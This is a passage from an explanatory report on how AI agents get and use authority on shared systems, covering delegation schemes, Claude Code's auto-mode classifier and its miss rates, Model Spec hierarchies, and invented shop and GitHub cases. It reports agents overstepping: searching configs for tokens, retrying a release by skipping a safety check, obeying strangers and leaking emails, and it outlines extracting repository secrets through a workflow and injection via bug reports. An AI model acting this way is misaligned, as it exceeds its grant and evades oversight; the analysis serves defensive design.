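| Number of permissions | 9 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

If the storage service checked only the agent's account, the agent would have 12 permissions, including access to contracts that Marta isn't allowed to see. If the agent used Marta's login, it would have nine, including access to the backups. Under the overlap rule, it has three.

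The task needs six permissions, so the agent can't finish it yet. The table shows whom Marta has to ask about each missing one. She is allowed to delete photos and the owner lets agents delete them too, so whoever manages the agent's account only has to add that permission. For the drafts, she needs the owner to change its decision. She can't open the contracts herself, so she needs either her own access or a colleague who can look up the licences.

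The task column is the hardest to fill in, because Marta may not have known about the captions until the agent started work. South observes that approving a flexible agent's access in advance conflicts with giving it only what it needs. MiniScope, also covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan. This helps if someone checks the plan. If the model alone determines what the task needs, it can widen T by proposing a more ambitious plan, and only the other three columns will limit its access.

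The owner's column may be hard to fill in for a different reason: many organisations have never decided what agents may do with each system. Two proposals from 2026 differ on where this permission should come from.

### Whether anyone with access may start a chain

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei represent permissions as a graph. Users, agents and folders are points, and relations such as "Bob may view this folder" or "Bob delegates to this agent" are lines between them. An agent may view a folder only if its chain of delegation starts with a user who may view that folder. The agent must also be working in a session that the system has assigned to the right part of the organisation.

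In one example, Bob is allowed to view a folder belonging to the engineering department, and he delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in that department, so it can view the folder. It loses access when the hour is up or when someone removes the session. A delegation can also require certain conditions or approval from several people, and it can limit how many times agents may pass it on.

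The system works out who may view a folder from three sets:

may view = human viewers ∪ (agents in the right part of the organisation ∩ agents with a chain from a human viewer)

Employees' access stays the same, and a company can add agents without rewriting its existing rules. Ibrahim and Li prove that the system follows the formula and measure how much time it adds on large synthetic sets of permissions. Neither result bears on whether Bob was entitled to delegate. In the example, anyone who can view the folder can start a delegation chain, as if every permission came with Lampson's copy flag.

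This would have mattered in the Kiro outage. If the AWS engineer's role was broader than AWS intended, it would still have been a valid basis for giving an agent permission to delete the environment. The session rule might have kept the agent out of that environment altogether, but it couldn't have separated what AWS let the engineer do himself from what AWS wanted him to delegate to an agent.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as "a subject of authority, not a source of it." In its scheme, each organisation keeps a record of who may act for it, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose approval. Someone can delegate to an agent only if this record permits it, and the grant must be narrower than their own authority.

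The grant records who made it, which version of the organisation's record it relied on, and whether the agent may delegate further. The system never edits an old grant, so a reviewer can later see what the agent was allowed to do on a given day. To check whether a grant is still valid, the system looks up the organisation's current record each time instead of relying on the grant itself. If the shop withdraws Marta's right to approve payments on Monday, her agent can't use it on Tuesday, even though its token doesn't expire for another week.

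Blackburn and colleagues designed the system mainly for payments. An agent might pay established suppliers up to a set amount without asking anyone, but a new supplier or a larger sum would need approval from a person with authority over that payment. The system also reserves money before each payment. If €1,000 remains in a budget and the agent requests two payments of €600 at once, the second request fails even though either would fit the budget alone.

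These rules are easier to write for payments than for most shared systems, because a payment has an amount and a recipient, whereas "tidy the team drive" could involve thousands of changes of very different importance. The authors are executives of ChainIT, which offers the system, and they illustrate it with a scenario rather than measurements.

A more basic assumption is that the organisation's record is complete and correct. If the shop's record left out implied and customary authority, Marta would need new approval for things she has been entitled to do for years. If Ivo filled the record by copying everyone's current permissions, he would copy any mistakes too, and the system would treat an overly broad role as one the company had deliberately chosen.

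Ibrahim and Li's framework could support a simpler solution, although it doesn't require it. For each permission, whoever sets up the system chooses which users can start a chain. Those users must hold the permission, but the system doesn't have to include everyone who holds it. The shop could add a relation called "may delegate" and accept chains only from people who have both that relation and the permission. Ivo would still have to decide who gets "may delegate" for each system, but he wouldn't have to write down everything else that each employee may do.

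## Checking single actions while the agent runs

Even when an agent's permissions are narrow, some decisions have to wait until it is working. If the shop lets Marta's agent delete product photos, someone may still want to check that it deletes the right ones. Marta could do this herself, or leave it to a second AI model or a colleague responsible for the photos.

### The user

Many agents ask the user for permission before taking certain actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they have something substantial to read.

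Users start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, traces 105 of them partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

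#### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested how well people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. The dangerous command did not run even when the tester allowed it.

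Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, 800 of which testers had approved. Testers stopped six that auto mode allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number of blocked commands only to 943.

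The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have read less carefully than someone looking at their own company's database. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the study is weak evidence about harder judgements, such as whether a folder belongs to a colleague. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and it published the results to support making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands.

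#### Clearer prompts

People did better in two smaller studies. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action based on a plain-language description.

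In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent then asks to send a file it has built from the raw invoices. An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name. A fuller version also shows the user's restriction, the file's history and what sending it would disclose.

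| Study | Reviewers | What they saw | Unwanted actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Ordinary permission prompt | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | Short description of the action | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | Restriction, history and combined effect | 76% |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Plain description of every action | 60% |

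The studies used different tasks, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Participants in the smaller studies saw at most 18 prompts in the main task, and at least a third of the actions were unwanted. An office worker may approve hundreds of harmless actions before a bad one appears, so they would probably do worse than the participants did.

The comparison within Hossain and colleagues' study is more reliable. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, since a plain chronological log with the same facts already raised refusals to 67.5%. With the fuller screen, people took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

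Letting users set rules in advance did not help. Yan asked a separate group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than for the people who had decided on every action.

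### The automated reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second AI model, the classifier. The agent can usually read files and edit the project's own files without a check, but most other actions go to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the classifier that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

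The classifier counts what the user asked for as authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user agrees to it. Anthropic illustrates this with two cases adapted from its internal incident log:

- A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation, but the agent had chosen the job, which could have been someone else's.
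- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

Auto mode is designed to block both actions. Anthropic's current documentation also lists protections for shared resources that the agent did not create. By default, the classifier blocks changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the resource the user named. It also blocks the agent from deleting a database or similar resource that existed before the session, unless the user named it. But the agent may delete the exact jobs it started earlier in the same session.

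A user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a force-push can overwrite other people's work on a branch, so the user has to name the branch and not just tell the agent "you can force-push". The approval normally covers only that one action.

These rules are useful when an agent fills in details the user left out. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request. In another case, auto mode stopped commands that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

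#### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. That version wrongly blocked about 40 of them (0.4%). It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

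Checks that wrongly block fewer ordinary actions tend to miss more unauthorised ones. Auto mode's quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. A slower second check reconsidered whatever the first had blocked. It removed most of the false alarms but let more unauthorised actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code) as permission for a force-push. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

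*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate of 81%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference supports the tester study, but less strongly than an experiment would, because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

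OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests inside OpenAI and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The tester study suggests that this review should involve more than another permission prompt in a long session.

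### Whether the user was entitled to agree

Suppose Marta needs a busy shared server and tells her agent, "Cancel job 4417." The job is Ivo's, and he needs its results in the morning. An ordinary permission prompt would only have Marta confirm what she already wants. Under auto mode's rules, her instruction can override the default block because she named both the action and the job. If the server lets her account cancel the job, Ivo may lose a night's work even though the check worked as intended.

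Both checks establish whether the user agreed to the action, but not whether the user was entitled to agree. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating the power to approve a particular request from control over the rule that permits it. Marta can approve the request but does not control the rule.

OpenAI's reviewer has the same limitation. According to OpenAI's account of running Codex safely, it can approve high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it doesn't expand what the agent can technically reach. It also doesn't give the user more authority.

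*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents must always ask the user before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off other confirmations. This guards against accidental submissions, but the same user still decides whether to submit.

#### Giving the reviewer a record of authority

An automated reviewer could check whether an agent is entitled to act if it knew who had granted what to whom. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* by keeping operations such as refunds and code releases the same and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation was active but forbidden after someone withdrew the delegation. Each reviewer judged 160 cases, half of them lawful.

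Two of the eight reviewers were right every time. Most of the others approved some forbidden operations and refused some permitted ones. One reviewer, designed to detect harmful content rather than check permissions, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

Adding another reviewer can also make the results worse. In a separate test with 1,215 requests written for formal permission systems, the best model wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that mistake but blocked 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

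Capable models can therefore apply a clear record of authority, at least in tests like these. The difficulty for Marta's company is supplying that record. The reviewer would need to know that job 4417 belongs to Ivo and whether he or the company allows Marta to cancel it. If nobody has recorded these facts, even a better model could only guess.

### Rules that users cannot lift

An owner can forbid some actions instead of relying on the user's judgement. In Claude Code, an administrator can do this through managed settings, which users can't override. Anthropic explains that these settings can disable auto mode or the mode that skips permission prompts.

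In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic distinguishes between "soft" and "hard" prohibitions. A user can lift a soft prohibition by specifically requesting the action, and a developer's personal exception can override one that the organisation wrote, but no request or exception lifts a hard prohibition. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the managed settings, which blocks them before they reach the classifier.

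If the shop uses such a rule to stop agents from cancelling jobs on the server, Marta's agreement no longer matters, so nobody has to work out whether she was entitled to give it. But the same rule would stop Ivo's agent from cancelling Ivo's own job. Rules like this suit actions that an owner never wants an agent to take, but work less well when whether an action should be allowed depends on who is asking.

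They also apply only to Claude Code, so Marta could avoid them by using a different agent. Restricting her server account would cover every agent that uses it, but would also limit what she can do by hand.

### A second person's approval

For actions that are sometimes acceptable, the owner can require approval from someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. GitHub does this with its coding agent, Copilot. Many projects require at least one person to approve a pull request before anyone adds it to the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if Copilot wrote the change, approval from the person who requested it doesn't count towards this requirement. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review. Otherwise, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and then approve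 it as if a colleague had written it.

The AWS engineers in the Kiro outage had no such check. But a second person's approval isn't enough if neither person has the authority to make the decision. For example, Tomas might agree to let Lena's agent delete a year of customer complaints, even though the shop never authorized either of them to decide that.

Traditional security rules are stricter about this. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces a rule from NIST, the American standards agency, under which two authorised people must approve an action. For changes to a system, a related NIST rule, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires two people who have the skills to judge the change and are accountable for it. NIST also suggests rotating these duties among staff to make collusion harder.

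Blackburn and colleagues' payment system also requires approvers to have authority, and it ties each approval to the exact payment, so a different amount or recipient needs a new approval. Tying approvals to exact details would help with other actions too. If Ivo approves deleting 40 customer records, his approval shouldn't cover a revised command that deletes 40,000.

The main drawback is that approvals take up people's time. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post, reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed the same. Meta responded with an automated system that has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. According to the post, these changes had one-fiftieth the incident rate of changes reviewed by people, but the system selects changes by risk, so people presumably review the harder ones.

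Since September 2026, GitHub has offered a similar option that lets administrators count Copilot's own approval towards the approvals a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A change approved this way may still be authorised, because the organisation has chosen to accept Copilot's approval, but there may no longer be a second person who has read the change and can answer for it. That may be acceptable for corrections to a help page, but much less so for code that deletes customer records.

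Owners can save their approvers' time by asking them about fewer actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 went beyond the area where the agent could work freely. The automated reviewer refused seven of these, and the agent stopped to ask the user about three. An approver who had to check all 720 would soon stop reading the requests.

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) argues that review should depend on who owns what an action affects and on the action's consequences. Under this approach, Marta's agent could rename photos all night without asking anyone, but a request to cancel job 4417 would go to Ivo, who could answer quickly because he knows what the job is for.

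## What the model should do when its user may lack authority

A request to cancel job 4417 will reach Ivo only if someone has set up a check that identifies the job as his. Many shared systems have no such check, so whether a mistaken request goes through depends on how the agent's model responds.

In another invented case from the furniture shop, the shared storage is full and uploads are failing. Lena tells her agent to delete "spring-originals", a 300 GB folder that nobody has opened for a year. It holds the unedited files from a photo shoot that Nadia, who runs the shop's marketing, plans to reuse in a catalogue. The storage service keeps no copies of deleted files. Lena's account can delete the folder, and she believes nobody needs it.

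### What the model can see

The model receives Lena's message, the agent's standing instructions and the results of its commands. It can find out that her login works, how big the folder is and perhaps who created the files. It usually can't see the shop's rules on deleting things, and it has no record of what Nadia told her colleagues. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that a model used through OpenAI's programming interface can't even tell whether it has an end user separate from the developer.

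Bayes' rule shows why a working login is such weak evidence here. It gives the odds that Lena has authority after the model learns something new:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | authority) / P(evidence | no authority)

Lena's login can delete the folder whether or not the shop wants her to decide, so testing it is almost certain to succeed either way and barely changes the odds that she is entitled to ask. Her confidence doesn't help much either, because people who are wrong about their authority often sound just as sure. She is probably entitled to ask, but only because most people who make such requests are. If 98 in 100 are, the odds are 49 to 1 before the agent tests the login and about 49 to 1 afterwards.

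### Whose instructions count

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It ranks Claude's "principals", the parties that direct it. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic comes first, then operators, who build products with Claude, and then users.

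The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar order. Its fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's other rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally defaults that context can override. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally wins. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with the earlier text and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

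OpenAI calls these "levels of authority", but they only determine which instruction a model should follow, not who may delete a folder. Neither company's ranking has a separate place for the owner of a shared system.

If the shop builds its own assistant, it becomes the developer or operator. It can write a rule in the standing instructions that only Nadia may approve deletions from marketing folders, and that rule would outrank Lena's request. But if Lena uses an agent from an outside company, that company is the developer, and the shop may have no way to give the agent instructions.

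The model might still come across the shop's rules in a file. Under the 2025 Model Spec, text that a model finds while working has no authority by default, so the model should treat a note saying "Ask Nadia before deleting" as information. The note is still a good reason to stop and ask. But users can implicitly give such text authority. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's own instruction files.

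Lawfare, which publishes analysis of law and security, criticises Anthropic's hierarchy for leaving its implications for developers and end users "thinly specified". Ranking operators above users doesn't by itself settle a disagreement between two users such as Lena and Nadia, so whoever sets up a shared assistant has to tell it which user decides what.

### Effects on other people

The 2025 Model Spec tells models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. Its examples include deleting files and expanding permissions. It asks models to prefer methods that are easy to undo and cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users". Before an irreversible step, a model should consider backing up the data or doing a trial run.

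In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails. The model suggests archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any it moved by mistake. Lena's agent could offer to move the folder to an archive outside the storage area that is full, which would free up space and keep Nadia's files.

The same version requires the user and the model to share an understanding of what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The model needs approval to go further, even when the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. It also must not collect credentials as a goal of its own. These rules would have covered the PocketOS deletion, where the agent used a token from an unrelated file. But they require approval only from the user or the developer.

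The 2026 version moved the section on side effects from the highest level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports that a Claude model thought the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change could matter more on a shared system, because users can explicitly override a user-level principle. If the wording about non-users still applies, Lena could tell the agent to ignore side effects and thereby waive a protection meant partly for Nadia.

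Other parts of the new version may still protect Nadia. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the circumstances of the people affected. These considerations are broader than a rule about irreversible deletions, so more depends on the model's judgement.

### Approvals passed on by someone else

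Suppose the agent points out that the files are Nadia's, and Lena replies, "Nadia's fine with it." Lena is reporting that Nadia approved. Her report may be true, but she couldn't have given that approval herself.

In a related case from the 2025 Model Spec, a developer tells a shop's assistant not to offer free shipping, then gives it a customer's written preferences to use for style only. The preferences include a closing phrase and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer asks for. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount, because the developer let the customer decide only the style.

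In another example, a user asks the model to follow the IT department's instructions on an internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, which now tells readers to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to point this out and ask the user to confirm. But the user may know no more about the page than the model does, and the IT department could give a much better answer.

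Both examples are also easier than Lena's case, because the instructions are plainly suspicious or contradict a stated rule. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. But he welcomes a new note that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

Delegation between agents makes it even harder to tell who approved something. As Anthropic explains, a helper agent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so every task looks fully authorised. If Lena had asked only for more space and her agent told a helper to delete "spring-originals", the helper couldn't tell that the agent had picked the folder. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the task before delegating it, while the task can still be compared with the user's request.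 It also reviews the helper's actions afterwards, but by then it can only add a warning, and Nadia's photos would already be gone.

### What models have done

Anthropic's internal incident log records further cases in which its agents went too far. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. After a login error, a third searched settings and configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. A fourth retried a release that a safety check had stopped, using an option that skipped the check.

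The company says it documented this pattern in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's testing and behaviour. It attributes the incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model understands the user's goal but takes initiative the user wouldn't approve. It also warns that the model may honestly mistake a shared resource for a test copy. The log doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed. The search for tokens is the most relevant incident here because the agent looked for any access that would work, without knowing what the tokens were for.

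These agents did more than their users had asked. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether agents would obey people they didn't work for. The paper's "owner" is the person an agent works for, and is closer to the user in the Replit and PocketOS cases. People other than the owner, including some the owner had never mentioned, asked the agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails.

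The agents did most of what these people asked and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as requests for the agents' own configuration files. One person asked an agent to find a way to put an image on the web. This work didn't benefit the owner and used computing time the owner was paying for.

The agents seem to have paid more attention to whether a request looked harmful than to who was making it. That approach would fail in Lena's case, because deleting year-old photos to free up space looks harmless. This was a case study, so it shows that such failures happen but is weak evidence of how often other agents would make them.

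Telling a model who has authority can help. In Wei and colleagues' simulated team chats, it helped one model, but two smaller models improved little.

Developers' own scores don't show how well models handle other people's property. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on a test of compliance with its Model Spec. The test covered only text conversations, and OpenAI said it planned to add agentic settings later. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI still says its models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

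### The cost of asking and the cost of acting

A model that demanded proof of authority before every step would frustrate the many users who do have authority, and they might switch to an agent that asks less. The proof would often be useless because the model can't easily verify a forwarded email or a screenshot. OpenAI's 2025 text tells models to assume good intentions and warns that constant requests for confirmation can teach users to approve everything automatically.

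But a model that treats access as proof of authority helps the few users who lack it at other people's expense. Whether a question is worth asking depends on four things. Let q be the probability that the user has authority, L the loss if the agent acts without it, r the chance that the question reveals the problem, and a the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

r × (1 − q) × L > a

Suppose q is 98%, a question takes two minutes, and losing the photos would mean 40 hours of work for the shop. If the agent moves the folder to an archive instead, a mistake takes ten minutes to fix. These numbers and the chances in the table are invented.

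| Planned action | Question to Lena | Chance it reveals the problem | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | "Are you sure?" | 2% | 1 minute |
| Delete the folder | "Nadia created these files. Has she agreed?" | 50% | 24 minutes |
| Move it to an archive | "Nadia created these files. Has she agreed?" | 50% | 6 seconds |

Only the second question, the one about Nadia, is worth two minutes of Lena's time, because it includes a fact she may not have known. Asking "Are you sure?" achieves little because she is sure.

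Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests would permanently change something that belongs to someone else, and that the user lacks authority for 10 of those. A model that never asks would go ahead with all 10. If each question takes two minutes of someone's time, asking about all 1,000 requests would take about 33 hours, while asking about only the 100 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Asking about the 100 would prevent five of the 10 losses if half of the questions about unauthorized requests revealed the problem. Asking about everything would probably prevent fewer, because people pay less attention after dozens of prompts, as Anthropic's tester study found.

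This is only a rough guide, since a model can't know these values exactly. Lena saves the two minutes but Nadia loses the photos, so a model that considers only the effects on its user will ask too rarely.

### Evidence that should change the response

The agent can often learn a lot by looking at the folder before it deletes anything.

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Lena created the folder and everything in it | Delete it |
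| The shop lets staff delete any folder unused for a year | Delete it and record the rule |
| Nadia created the files | Tell Lena and offer to archive the folder |
| A note says to ask Nadia first | Leave the folder alone until Nadia agrees |
| The shop lets only Nadia approve deletions | Refuse and tell Lena who can approve |

The second row depends on where the rule comes from. If the shop put it in the agent's standing instructions, the agent can rely on it. If the agent finds the rule in a document that anyone can edit, the agent should check who wrote the rule before deleting anything permanently.

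Lena's claim that Nadia agreed is harder to judge. Suppose Nadia's name on the files lowers the probability that Lena has authority to 70%, and Lena then says that Nadia agreed yesterday. Her claim is evidence that she has authority, because people rarely say such a thing when it's false. If she is 12 times as likely to say it when she has authority as when she doesn't, the probability rises to about 97%.

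Most people in an office would accept that. But 40 hours of work are at stake, so the remaining 3% risk means an expected loss of about 83 minutes, far longer than it takes to message Nadia. In the meantime, the agent can archive the folder to get uploads working again, without accusing Lena of lying.

If the agent can't archive the folder, waiting does more harm because uploads are failing. But the failures don't make it more likely that Lena has the authority to delete it, so the agent should first look for something else to delete, such as old exports that Lena made herself.

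The agent should not contact Nadia unasked, at least under OpenAI's 2025 rules. They let a model advise a user on how to approach a colleague but forbid it to message the colleague on its own initiative. They also bar it from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and give whistleblowing as an example. These limits are sensible when the model knows only some of the facts, since an unexpected message could get Lena into trouble for an innocent mistake. The agent can instead draft a message for Lena to send.

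If Lena refuses to ask Nadia and insists on the deletion, OpenAI's rules give the agent less guidance. The 2025 version tells models to push back politely but respect the user's final decision. That works well when the decision affects only the user, but this one also affects Nadia, so the agent should decline to delete the folder and explain why. The refusal barely inconveniences Lena, who can still delete the folder herself in a few seconds, and she would then do so knowing that the files are Nadia's.

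The shop could avoid this standoff by letting its agents message a folder's creator before deleting anything permanently. The agent could then ask Nadia directly, and Lena wouldn't have to vouch for her.

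## A shared code repository, worked through step by step

Ines volunteers on a free software project that prints shipping labels. Thirty users have reported that long addresses run off the edge of the label, and she wants an agent to work through their reports overnight. Ines and her project are invented, but the settings and rules she must work with are real.

The project keeps its code in a GitHub repository. Contributors make changes on a branch so the main version stays unchanged while they work. They then open a pull request to ask others to review the branch. If the changes are good, someone merges the branch, adding the changes to the main version. The project makes its releases from the main version, so a mistake normally reaches users only after someone has merged it.

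The repository belongs to an organisation, a kind of GitHub account that a group shares. Ravi is one of the organisation's owners, and Ines has the write role on the repository.

### What the roles allow

GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* describes five roles, called read, triage, write, maintain and admin. The table covers the last three. A protected branch has extra rules, such as a required approval before anyone merges into it.

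| Action | Write | Maintain | Admin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change code on ordinary branches | yes | yes | yes |
| Approve and merge pull requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Close or reassign anyone's bug reports | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit or delete other people's comments | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a release | yes | yes | yes |
| Change automated builds and their stored passwords | yes | yes | yes |
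| Save changes directly to a protected branch | no | yes | yes |
| Merge into a protected branch without an approving review | no | no | yes |
| Give people access or change the branch rules | no | no | yes |
| Delete the repository | no | no | yes |

Organisation owners have admin access to every repository the organisation holds.

Despite its name, the write role lets Ines publish a release or delete a colleague's comments as well as change code. If the agent uses her login, it can do everything in the first six rows, although fixing labels requires only the first. In Lampson's terms, she has access without the copy flag, so she can't give the agent a role of its own. Only an admin can add someone to the repository.

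### What a write role can reach through automated builds

Most projects have GitHub run their tests and prepare their releases automatically. The instructions are in a workflow, a file in the repository that lists commands and when to run them. Some of these commands need passwords, which the project stores on GitHub as "secrets".

GitHub doesn't display a secret's value after someone has saved it, but anyone who can write to the repository can usually get at it indirectly. Suppose the label project has stored the token it uses to upload new versions to its download site:

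1. The agent adds a workflow that names this secret and runs whenever someone changes the agent's branch.
2. It saves the file to its branch, which starts the workflow.
3. GitHub gives the workflow the token.
4. The workflow uploads a new version of the program, or sends the token somewhere else.

This happens without a merge, so telling the agent to stay on its own branch doesn't prevent it. GitHub hides secrets in each run's logs, but it can miss one that a command has transformed, for example by reversing the text.

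The token might belong to the whole organisation rather than to this repository. GitHub lets organisations share a secret between several repositories. Owners can restrict it to a list, but they may have made it available to every repository for convenience. The write role on the label program could then give the agent access to the password for the project's website, so an assessment of the agent's reach has to include secrets as well as code.

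An agent fixing labels has no obvious reason to do any of this. But it will read 30 bug reports, and anyone with a GitHub account can file one. A stranger could hide instructions in a report, and the agent might follow them using Ines's access.

GitHub (2021) describes a remedy using an example company, MonaCorp, which ties its production password to an "environment" that only workflows on the main branch can use. Merging into the main branch requires approval from a named team. To use the password anywhere else, someone would have to merge a change to the workflow, and the team would see the change first. This protects the password even from people with the write role, provided the team reads changes to workflows carefully.

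### Who can authorise the agent

Ravi can give the agent a role in a minute, but that doesn't mean the decision is his. The employer decides in a company, while in a volunteer project the decision may belong to a council, the maintainers of each part of the code, or the contributors as a whole.

In July 2026, Jonathan Corbet, who looks after the Linux kernel's documentation, had the access to change the kernel's rules on AI tools but doubted that he had the authority. In Corbet (2026), *coding-assistants*, he circulated a change he had already put on a branch. He was nervous about going further because "I don't think it's my role to set this sort of policy", so he asked the project's technical advisory board, where the rules had originated, whether it agreed.

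If the label project has no rule on agents, Ines should ask its governing group and not just whichever admin is online. An answer from Ravi alone would still be much better than none, since the other contributors chose him to manage access.

#### GitHub's approval settings

Once the project has agreed, its owners can approve the connection itself. How they do so depends on what the agent uses:

- An OAuth app acts for the person who connects it. Owners can require their own approval before members use one with the organisation's repositories.
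- A GitHub App has its own identity. An owner, or in some cases a repository's admin, installs it and chooses which repositories it can open.
- A fine-grained personal access token is a key that a member creates for particular repositories and permissions. Owners can insist on approving each one.
- A classic personal access token has broader scopes and isn't limited to chosen repositories. Owners can block these tokens from the organisation.

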